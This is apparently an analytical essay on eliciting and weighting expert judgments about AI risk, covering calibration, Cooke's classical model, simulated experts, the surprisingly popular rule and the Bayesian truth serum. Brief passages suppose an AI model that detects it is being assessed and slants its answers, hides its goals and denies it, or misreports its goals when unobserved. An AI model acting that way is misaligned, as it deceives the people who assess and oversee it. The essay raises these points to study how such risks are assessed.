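Experts are usually overconfident. *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge et al., 2010) tested the four-step question in three studies. Two groups of epidemiologists and public health experts, with 21 and 24 members, predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. The experts were still overconfident, since ranges that should have contained the right answer 80% of the time contained it 68.1% of the time on average. But this was a clear improvement on earlier studies, and two of the paper's three studies suggested that the four-step question worked better than asking for a range at a set confidence level.

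An expert's standing doesn't seem to be a good substitute either. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would do on sets of questions, then compared these predictions with the scores. The experts largely agreed about who would do well, but their rankings were a poor guide to who actually did. If AI risk is similar, an analyst who gives more weight to senior or well-regarded experts, or to those who rate themselves highly, will mostly be weighting answers by reputation.

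Both studies used questions with known answers, so the researchers could measure the overconfidence and, in principle, correct for it by scoring each expert's ranges. An analyst who asks experts how likely alignment by default is has no answers to score against. Experts may be more modest about questions this uncertain, but they get no feedback from past mistakes on them, so it is hard to be optimistic about their calibration.

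### How SaferAI asked

SaferAI changed how it questioned experts between its first study and its later models. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports the first study, a two-hour online workshop with cybersecurity experts. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with help from an AI system, supposing in turn that each of five hacking puzzles was the hardest the system could reliably solve. The starting point was 25% without AI. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

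Each expert gave one probability and a short reason. The team fitted a curve through the estimates, giving less weight to puzzles on which the experts disagreed more. It therefore used disagreement between experts, rather than their stated confidence, as a measure of uncertainty. Disagreement and uncertainty often go together, but a panel can also agree on a number that nobody has much evidence for.

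The team also threw out two experts' answers after confirming in conversation that the experts had misread the question. A confidence rating might not have revealed the mistake, so written reasons and follow-up conversations are more useful for catching misreadings.

The nine cyberattack models that followed in December 2025 used the four-step question. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. It had ten risk factors, each at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 sets of four numbers per round, or 400 numbers over two rounds, plus the reasons. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline in the briefing material, apparently without noticing the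 baseline. Another gave identical answers for every capability level of one factor. These may have been considered judgments, but fatigue seems at least as likely.

A range around a probability makes sense in these models because experts were estimating how often attackers of a certain kind would succeed at a step, averaged over many attempts. That success rate exists even if nobody has measured it. SaferAI asked only for uncertainty about each number *within* the model, so an expert who thought the model had left out an important kind of attack could not record that in the range. MTAIR's meta-uncertainties, such as the chance that the model has the wrong structure, would need separate questions.

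For each expert and each factor, SaferAI fitted a distribution to the best guess and the range, so the distribution was narrower when the expert stated more confidence. It then ran the model many times, each time picking one expert at random, with an equal chance for each, and drawing every factor from that expert's distributions. This keeps each expert's views together, which is an advantage over averaging the factors separately. But stated confidence did not affect how much weight an expert received, so someone who was barely confident counted as much as someone who was nearly certain.

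Low confidence can even move the panel's result toward the unsure expert's estimate. For quantities such as damage, the team used a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. Suppose two experts both think the most likely damage is $10 million. If one sets the lowest and highest possible values at $8 million and $12 million, the mean of her distribution is $10 million. If the other sets them at $1 million and $45 million, his mean is about $14.3 million, so his uncertainty raises the panel's expected damage. That is reasonable if very large losses are a real possibility, but people who say that an unsure expert should count for less usually expect the opposite.

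Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group mean. They reasoned that someone far from the group's average should be less sure. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between the width of the range and this distance. It varied from 0.08, almost no relationship, to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts seem to have taken their disagreement with the group into account much more than others did.

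The team added that the whole group could be wrong. The test has a further problem when assumptions are debated. Ada and Ben are equally far from their mean of 0.5, so by this test both should be equally unsure. There is a reasonable argument for this, since learning that an equally informed person disagrees is some reason to doubt oneself. But if Ada has examined Ben's theory and found a mistake in it, she has no reason to widen her range just because he still believes it.

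A small experiment suggests that experts can spot false probabilities in a field they know. SaferAI sent a reviewer twelve probabilities from a cyberattack model, three of which it had deliberately falsified, and warned him that some might be false. He objected to all three. For example, when the team had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85%, he suggested about 60%. This result is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one reviewer who had been warned, and he called two of the false numbers only a little high. He could also draw on real attacks, while an expert reviewing the assumption of alignment by default would have no comparable cases.

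### How the study of 272 experts asked

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study from late 2025, in which experts rated their own expertise and gave their answers as distributions. The three-round Delphi study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to dangerous AI capabilities. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round. After each round, the experts saw charts of everyone's answers along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

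For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause in the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming the world carries on as usual, and once assuming governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% if the world carries on as usual and about 12% with those efforts.

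This format is better than asking for a single level because it records uncertainty about how bad the harm will be, but it does not record how well supported the probabilities are. An expert who puts 20 points on "catastrophic" after years of research gives the same answer for that level as one who has no idea and puts 20 points on each of the five levels. The study's confidence intervals don't measure that support either. The interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the *average* might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, so with a thousand experts it would be very narrow even if they were all guessing.

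In Saeri and colleagues' study, experts said which of the 24 risks they knew about and rated the severity of only those, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The researchers then reported the mean rating. In effect, experts set their own weight on each risk to either one or zero. In their methods, the researchers describe no further weighting by confidence.

This sort of filter is attractive because few people know about both fraud and bioweapons. But the researchers acknowledge that their experts may have had heightened concern about their own areas. The choice of raters might affect the rankings. Overreliance on AI came eighth of 24 when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when only those who claimed expertise in it rated its severity. The two questions were different, so the filter may not have caused the gap. The self-declared experts were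 the less worried group here, which suggests that the bias does not always run in one direction.

The ratings for one of the 24 risks, that AI systems themselves might suffer harm, show what can go wrong without a confidence question. The experts rated this risk low, but their written comments revealed that several of them had not known how to apply the scale, which described harm to people and institutions, and that their ratings reflected this confusion. The researchers left the risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to interpret the low scores as a sign that it was unimportant. They could do this only because they had asked for comments; from the ratings alone, readers would have concluded that the experts were not very concerned.

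### Language models as simulated experts

Few experts will give 400 numbers, so researchers have started asking language models to play the experts. SaferAI wrote five character descriptions, such as an experienced "red team" operator who breaks into companies' systems to test them, and had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each one. SaferAI also warned the model that it had been overconfident in the past. Like the human experts, the model gave a best guess, a range and its confidence in the range.

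On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human experts'. But they predicted less extra risk from AI than the humans did for quantities such as the number of attackers, and the gap grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. They were also less uncertain than the humans, especially about the most capable systems, where more uncertainty seems warranted because nobody has seen such systems yet.

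Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They used other researchers' scores for AI agents on three sets of hacking tasks, hid one score at a time, and asked a panel of five simulated experts to predict it from the rest. With two leading models from 2025, predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and tasks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three sets, which suggests that the predictions normally depended on relevant knowledge.

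The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against interpreting them as calibrated intervals. So even where simulated experts give accurate best guesses, an analyst shouldn't use their stated confidence without checking it. The test was also fairly easy in one important respect, because the panels could see how similar agents had done on the same tasks, and no comparable results exist for alignment by default.

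Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which they call "epistemic circularity," that the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. A more capable model might recognize that it is taking part in a risk assessment and slant its answers. This matters more for questions about whether AI systems hide their goals than for questions about ransomware. A model that hides its goals could deny doing so, so the analyst can't rely on a denial without already knowing that the model is honest. A model's answers also reflect its training data, which includes the existing human debate. Five characters played by one model therefore don't provide five independent opinions, and their agreement adds little evidence.

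The same objection applies less strongly to human experts. They also learn from each other's papers, and some work for the companies whose systems they assess. But they don't all share one set of trained weights, and an analyst can ask them who funds their work.

A safer use for simulated experts is to test the questions, because this doesn't require trusting the models' probabilities. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware study with simulated panels, one set of estimates differed systematically from the human experts'. They read the models' written reasoning and traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question about what experts should assume. They then clarified the wording, ran the panel again and got consistent estimates. An analyst could do the same in an afternoon before consulting any human experts.

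## Weighting experts by their record on checkable questions

An expert who says she is 90% sure may be right nine times in ten or only two times in ten. One way to find out is to ask her questions with checkable answers and count how often she is right. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, used this idea to build a method for weighting experts, which he called the classical model. Scientists have since used it to assess volcanic hazards during the eruption on Montserrat, the melting of ice sheets, and foodborne disease for the World Health Organization. They have also published the results of dozens of panels, so outsiders can check how well the weights work.

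### How the classical model works

Besides the questions the analyst cares about, each expert answers a set of *seed questions* from their own field. The expert does not know the answers to these, but the analyst does or soon will. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and 48 experts estimated how many were positive (the answer was 200).

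For each question, the expert gives three numbers, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second, and a 95% chance of being below the third. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If her probabilities are accurate, the true answers should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

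Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. After N seed questions, let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the fractions of true answers that fell into each bin. The test statistic is

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)],

where an empty bin adds nothing. The statistic is zero if the fractions match her probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. Her *calibration score* is the chance that someone with accurate probabilities would get a statistic at least this large through bad luck. Statisticians call this a p-value. The analyst looks it up in a standard table (chi-square with three degrees of freedom), which is only approximate for a small number of questions. A score near 1 means that her record fits her stated probabilities well, and a score near 0 means that it hardly fits at all.

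Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions.

| | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert X | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert Y | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.000005 |

For X, the sum in the brackets is 0 + 0.053 − 0.047 + 0.069, or 0.075, and multiplying by 20 gives 1.5. One of the ten answers fell outside X's 90% ranges, as expected, while eight fell outside Y's. Y may still know the subject well, since her middle estimates could all have been close and her ranges much too narrow.

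Calibration alone would be a poor basis for weights. An expert who gave enormous ranges that caught all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would still score 0.55. The classical model therefore also has an *information score*, which is higher when an expert concentrates probability on a small part of the possible range. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true answer, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst compares the expert's distribution with a background distribution that is normally spread evenly over this interval. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the interval that the expert's four bins take up, the score is

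0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄).

The information score is the relative entropy of the expert's distribution against the background. Suppose the question is what percentage the best AI system will score on a new test by December, and the extended interval runs from 5 to 65. X's quantiles of 20, 30 and 45 give an information score of 0.54, while Y's quantiles of 37, 40 and 43 give 1.76. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the seed questions.

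An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If the two information scores above are also the averages, X's weight is 0.68 × 0.54, or about 0.37, and Y's is about 0.000009. Even without a cutoff, X's weight is roughly 40,000 times Y's. Y's narrow ranges barely help her, because information scores usually differ by a small factor and calibration scores by several powers of ten.

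The analyst chooses the cutoff that makes the weighted combination of experts score best on the seed questions. The cutoff also discourages gaming, because with it an expert maximizes her long-run expected score only by giving the quantiles she believes. But this protection covers only the seed questions, so an expert who answers them honestly and earns most of the weight can still exaggerate on the disputed claim.

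One version of the model lets stated confidence affect the weights. The analyst uses a separate information score for each question instead of an average, so an expert counts for less on questions where they give a wide range. SaferAI's cyberattack models did not include this adjustment. Cooke warns that this version works only if experts can tell which questions they know less about, and says there is anecdotal evidence that training helps.

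Suppose X is Ben, who gives claim A a probability of 0.1, and Y is Ada, who gives it 0.9. The weighted average of their answers is 0.100 to three decimal places. Ada may have spent ten years studying how training shapes an AI system's goals, but that doesn't affect the result unless it helped her with the seed questions. The analyst would also be combining two probabilities for a single event using weights that the experts earned by giving ranges.

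### Performance weights against equal weights

The obvious alternative is to weight every expert equally, which requires no seed questions. Colson and Cooke compared the two methods on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017). The panels had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. When Colson and Cooke scored both methods on the same seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights did better in all but one study.

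Scoring a weighted panel on the seed questions used to set its weights is an easy test. Testing it on the questions the analyst cares about would be better, but the answers to those rarely become known. Researchers therefore hold back some seed questions, calculate the weights from the rest and see how well the weighted panel predicts the answers to the ones they held back.

The first such tests were not very favorable to performance weights. In 2008 Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng then repeated the exercise across 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but they found no significant difference when they extended the set to 40.

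Colson and Cooke reply that holding back one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, their records are equally good, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If one of the tails is held back, the first expert's record looks four times as good as the second's, and the combined forecast for heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. The held-back tail gets only 32%. Holding back a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always favor the expert who gave the held-back result the lower probability. Over ten tosses, this makes the weighted forecast look about 100 times worse than it should.

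In their own test, they held back a fifth of the seed questions and averaged the results over every possible way of choosing them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. Their combined score was typically 1.44 times that of equal weights, down from 3.36 times before. Holding back two questions out of ten probably leaves some of the bias shown in the coin example, so the true advantage may be a little larger.

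Cooke and colleagues later extended the comparison to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. The overall score multiplies calibration by information, and performance weights won entirely because their narrower ranges gave them a much higher information score.

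Whether this is a good trade depends on the decision. An engineer choosing the height of a sea wall would welcome a range half as wide with only slightly worse calibration. Someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe has more reason to fear false precision and might prefer the wider range. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers, and the main comparison uses his own score. However, his data are public, and an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which Cooke did not co-write, found that performance weights did better in 45 of 62 studies.

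Results for simple best guesses depend less on Cooke's score. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the experts' medians typically gave 1.46 times the error of combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. It gave 1.65 times the error of doing the same with performance weights. The ratio of these two figures suggests that performance weights cut the error left after equal weighting by only about 12%. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions, which an analyst can do without seed questions.

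The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every set of 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight went from no weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. The method often relies on one person. In 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the version analysts use most often scored exactly the same as the best single expert. Relying on one person may be fine for a measurement, but for a debated assumption it would mean choosing one expert's theory because of a few answers about something else.

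### Luck and lasting differences between experts

With only ten questions, X may have scored well by luck. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts. For each of 44 studies, they made 1,000 scrambled panels by randomly shuffling the answers to each seed question among the panel members. A scrambled expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another person's answer to the second.

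If experts differ only by luck, a real panel's scores should resemble those of its scrambled versions. But if some experts are reliably better than others, scrambling should mix good and bad experts' answers together and remove the extreme scores. In 16 of the 44 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in more than 95% of the scrambled panels, compared with about two studies expected by luck alone. The real panels also tended to have higher best scores, lower worst scores and a larger spread than the scrambled ones.

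The evidence was weaker when Marti and colleagues separately analyzed the 17 studies that had asked for five quantiles instead of three. The average score was still significantly higher in the real panels (p = 0.024), but the differences in the spread and the best score were not significant. In the later set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues estimated that luck might adequately explain the results in about a fifth. They also found that chance accounted less well for the very bad scores than for the very good ones. Seed questions may therefore be better for identifying experts whose ranges are unreliable than for finding the single best expert.

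Cooke and colleagues also argue that rejecting the luck explanation means rejecting the idea that equal weights are at least as good. This does not follow, because experts can have lasting differences that ten questions measure too poorly to be useful. In a study on the effectiveness of surgical procedures, for example, the real panel had a higher average calibration score than 91% of its scrambled versions, which suggests that the experts did differ. Yet in Colson and Cooke's test, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights on that panel, their worst result in the 33 studies.

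### Seed questions about AI

The most obvious seed questions for AI risk come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. These cover AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress, but also bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. For questions too distant to check, the tournament instead rewarded participants for how well they predicted other people's forecasts.

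The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions. Weighting the two groups by these results would therefore give them similar weight. The groups had disagreed about the long-run risk from AI, so at the group level, near-term accuracy was not associated with higher or lower risk estimates. Their accuracy might still differ by subject, since a group could do better on AI and worse on energy. An analyst interested in AI could use only the AI questions, but that would leave far fewer than 38.

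If the most accurate individual forecasters gave low estimates of the risk, that would be some evidence for those estimates. But the pattern could also arise because people who generally expect little to change do well on many three-year questions and tend to consider catastrophes unlikely. They could be right about most years and still be wrong about the year a catastrophe happens. If AI progress instead beat most forecasts, people who expected fast progress would score well on the AI questions. Many of them would also be worried about the risk, but their scores would not show that fast progress leads to disaster.

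The answers to AI seed questions also tend to depend on each other. The classical model's test assumes that the answers fall into an expert's bins independently, so that each miss is new evidence against the expert. But one breakthrough in training methods could raise scores on half a dozen benchmarks. Suppose an expert's ten answers fall 0, 3, 3 and 4 in the four bins, because scores on four benchmarks jumped after a single advance that he did not foresee. His calibration score is 0.008, about an eightieth of X's, although he made only one mistake. His score would have been much higher if the analyst had asked about just one of the four benchmarks. A good set of seed questions would therefore cover different parts of the subject, such as costs, accidents, government decisions and the results of safety tests, with only a few questions about benchmarks.

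A newer source is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030, the median expert gave a 10% chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Assuming slow progress, the median was 2%. The same people answered questions about this decade, so an analyst could eventually compare their near-term records with their long-run estimates. This wave has no outcomes to score yet, so it doesn't show whether the experts or the superforecasters are more accurate.

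Some of the LEAP questions would work better as seeds than others. The FBI reports cybercrime losses each year (nearly $21 billion in 2025), and experts can easily give quantiles for such a figure. But the panel gave separate forecasts for different speeds of AI progress. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. Even after the FBI publishes the 2026 total, nobody will know which forecast to score until 2030. An analyst who wants to score the question sooner should also ask for an unconditional forecast.

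A question's exact wording can also distort an expert's score. LEAP asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert and superforecaster both gave even odds that it would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count, because Anthropic had already released them. A forecaster who expected governments to step in very soon would have been right in substance but would get no credit. Strict rules are needed so that everyone agrees on the answer, but with only ten questions, one such technicality could change an expert's weight a great deal.

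### Whether calibration carries over to conceptual claims

Bolger and Rowe made the main objection to the classical model in 2015, well before anyone tried to apply it to AI. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) summarizes the dispute. Bolger and Rowe argue that seed questions mostly measure skill at describing uncertainty, so someone who knows little about the field but has a good feel for probabilities can outscore a specialist whose estimates are closer to the truth but whose ranges are too narrow. They see no reason to think this skill makes someone better at answering the analyst's question. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to measure calibration rather than accuracy, and that there is no reason to think calibration fails to carry over from the seed questions to the analyst's question.

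Cooke's method assumes that experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers can be checked, will also do well on the target questions. This is reasonable for ice sheets, where both sets of questions are about measurable quantities that the same experts study. It is much less secure for alignment by default, a claim that depends on a theory of how training shapes goals in systems that don't exist yet. An expert could be excellent at predicting benchmark scores and have no idea whether an aligned system will stay aligned as it becomes more capable.

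Rae and Alexander suggest that an expert might forecast better than others because of private information, an understanding of causes, or a general talent for extending past trends. Seed questions about the next three years will mostly pick out people with good information or a talent for trends, but a dispute over alignment depends mainly on causes. Rae and Alexander also conclude that every kind of expertise is weakest where there is little relevant history and the causes are poorly understood. If so, there may be no expert whose opinion deserves much weight, which is a bigger problem for the analyst than finding the right weights.

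The best defense of Cooke's method is that a poor record is still relevant to questions that can't be checked. Y's 90% ranges missed eight answers out of ten on questions from her own field, where she had evidence and could expect someone to check. It would be strange to take her 90% at face value on a question where she has less evidence and expects no check. Equal weighting ignores her record. The scrambling experiment also suggests that such habits usually persist from one question to the next, at least within a single session.

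I think this reply is right about Y's probability but doesn't justify the classical model's weights. Y's record is a reason to think her 0.9 is too extreme, not that X's theory is correct. If the analyst lowers Y's estimate to 0.7 to correct for her overconfidence, then averages it equally with X's 0.1, the result is 0.4. The classical model gives 0.1 because it transfers nearly all of Y's weight to X. The 0.7 is only a guess, since ten answers about other quantities aren't enough to determine how far to move her estimate of this one, but lowering her estimate addresses the overconfidence that the seed questions revealed.

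In a model like Carlsmith's, performance weights are most useful for the parts that resemble the seed questions, such as the cost of building a capable system or the number of cyberattacks in a year. For the debated assumptions, an analyst could use the seed questions to find badly overconfident experts and ask them to reconsider their probabilities, without using the scores to choose between rival theories.

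Analysts may also be able to find seed questions closer to the disputed claims. Cooke and colleagues suggest treating each target question as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice, then looking for similar experiments that someone has done but not yet published. For example, an AI company might have unpublished results on how often a trained model misreported its goals when it seemed to be unobserved. Ada and Ben should predict different numbers if their theories apply to present systems. Whoever does badly can still argue that more advanced systems will behave differently, so before they see the results, the analyst should ask each of them which results would count against their theory.

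## Weighting experts when no answer can be checked

For many disputed claims about AI, nobody will have suitable unpublished results, and a good set would need many seed questions. In Telling the Future's *The forecasting proficiency test*, a veteran of the project that identified the first superforecasters estimates that it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Some researchers therefore ask experts to predict what the other experts will say. The analyst can check these predictions as soon as the survey closes, even if nobody ever settles the claim itself.

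### Surprisingly popular answers

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be outnumbered, because people who know about Harrisburg tend to know that many others don't.

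Prelec and colleagues therefore choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60% of respondents say yes, but respondents predicted on average that 75% would. "No" got 40% of the votes when people expected 25%, so the rule selects it as the "surprisingly popular" answer.

To see why this can work, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. Everyone knows these two figures but not which case is real, so everyone predicts that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If Philadelphia is not the capital, 60% will say yes, which is the bottom of that range and therefore below the average prediction.

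The 75% follows if everyone starts with odds of 4 to 3 that Philadelphia is the capital and then consults their own memory. Someone whose memory points to yes raises the probability to two-thirds and predicts a yes vote of 2/3 × 90% + 1/3 × 60%, or 80%. Someone whose memory points to no lowers it to a quarter and predicts 67.5%. Since 60% of people have memories that point to yes, the average prediction is 75%.

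Asking people how confident they are can't replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues constructed two questions on which, even if everyone reasons perfectly, two-thirds of respondents say yes with 67% confidence and one-third say no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to one question and yes to the other, so no formula based only on votes and confidence could get both right.

In their experiments, covering 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items where they also asked for confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than votes weighted by confidence. The improvement over majority voting was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The team also asked 25 dermatologists to judge photographs of skin lesions, and asked art professionals and students to price modern artworks. The professionals and the students were both reluctant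 to value any artwork at more than $30,000, since most are not worth that much. The rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for an "expensive" verdict from 50% to about 25%.

The evidence for the rule is weaker when the questions are about the future. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports a study in which the rule did worse than majority voting among the 32 participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, but slightly better than the alternatives among those who had scored highest on a knowledge test. The rule may need a panel in which some people know more, and self-rated expertise is a poor way to find those people.

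### Two theories and the same evidence

The proof that the rule works assumes that respondents start with the same probabilities, agree on how likely each piece of evidence would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and differ only in which evidence they have seen. It also assumes that they can work out how others would vote and that the panel is very large. Even then, as Prelec and colleagues point out, the rule finds the answer that best fits the available evidence, and that evidence may be misleading.

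Suppose Ada gives a probability of 0.9 to claim A, that ordinary training leaves advanced AI systems with goals nobody intended, and Ben gives it 0.1. They have read the same papers and discussed them at length, but they still disagree because their theories differ. If they had started with the same probabilities and the same view of what each result would mean, they would now agree.

Suppose six experts on a panel of ten share Ada's view and four share Ben's. If everyone knows about the split, they will all predict that 60% will say yes, and neither answer will be surprisingly popular. But if Ada's side mostly talk to each other and expect 85% to say yes, while Ben's side correctly expect 60%, the average prediction is 75%, so the rule selects "no". The figures match those in the Philadelphia example, but here nobody on Ben's side knows a fact that Ada's side has missed.

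If Ada's side correctly expect 60% and Ben's side expect only 20%, the average prediction is 44% and the rule selects "yes". This happens because Ben's side overestimated their own support, even though nobody's evidence or opinion about claim A has changed.

The choice of experts can have the same effect. Field's survey included AI safety researchers, other academics and people in industry. If a panel is mostly safety researchers but its members expect a cross-section of AI experts, more of them will probably answer "yes" than they predict, because of who is on the panel. An analyst can reduce this problem by telling the experts who else is taking part.

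The rule is better suited to claims where some experts have seen evidence that others lack. One example is the claim that a leading AI company has caught its own model pursuing an unintended goal in an internal test. Employees who had seen such a result would agree, and they would expect most outsiders to disagree.

### The Bayesian truth serum

So far the experts have answered honestly. In practice, some may worry about their reputation or their employer, and anyone who wants "no" to win could falsely predict that few people will choose it. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec introduced in 2004, is a scoring system that discourages both kinds of dishonesty. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the panel will give each possible answer. The score for someone who gives answer k is

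ln(xₖ/yₖ) + α × [the sum, over every possible answer j, of xⱼ × ln(pⱼ/xⱼ)].

Here xₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and yₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. pⱼ is the person's own prediction of the share for answer j, and α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions matter. The first part is higher for answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

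Suppose 60% of a large panel say yes, everyone predicted that 75% would, and α is 1. The first part of the score is ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for those who said no, and ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, for those who said yes. Everyone loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction, so the total score is 0.42 for "no" and −0.28 for "yes".

The scoring rewards honesty because people who hold an opinion usually take it as some evidence that others hold it too. Someone who believes "no" expects that answer to be more common than the average person predicts, so she expects it to score well. This reasoning assumes that everyone else is honest, that the panel is large and, like the surprisingly popular rule, that everyone shares the same starting point. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which the truth serum made people more honest in online surveys.

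But an honest answer can still be wrong. If the truth serum works perfectly on the panel of ten, the analyst will learn that six experts sincerely believe claim A and four reject it. The scores do not show which side is right, because each side scores higher when the other side overestimates its own support. An analyst who used the scores as reliability weights would therefore have the same problem as with the surprisingly popular rule.

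A panel of ten is also very small for this method. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the truth serum to train language models not to tell users what they want to hear, and scores responses in groups of 64. The paper notes that each response slightly affects the totals used to score it, and that this effect is inversely proportional to the size of the group, so it would be over six times as large with ten experts. Prelec's alternative formula for small groups avoids this by leaving the people being compared out of the totals. The sycophancy paper shows that the method can be used in AI research, but it doesn't test whether the method helps to weight experts on AI risk.

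### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a simpler incentive. They divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median forecast. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best strategy should be to do the same.

A June 2021 experiment tested reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for matching another group's forecasts. It asked 1,284 people from an online survey site ten questions about outcomes at the end of the month, such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases. People were randomly assigned to one of three groups. One could win $100 prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the control group's prizes were drawn by lot. Errors were measured in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower scores are better. The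 median score was −0.53 in the accuracy group, −0.52 in the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 in the control group. On a measure that covered people's full ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than rewards for accuracy (−0.51 against −0.61).

Reciprocal scoring motivated people almost as well as scoring them against the truth did, at least on ordinary short-term questions. The experiment compared ways of rewarding individuals, so it doesn't show that weighting people by their reciprocal scores would beat a plain average.

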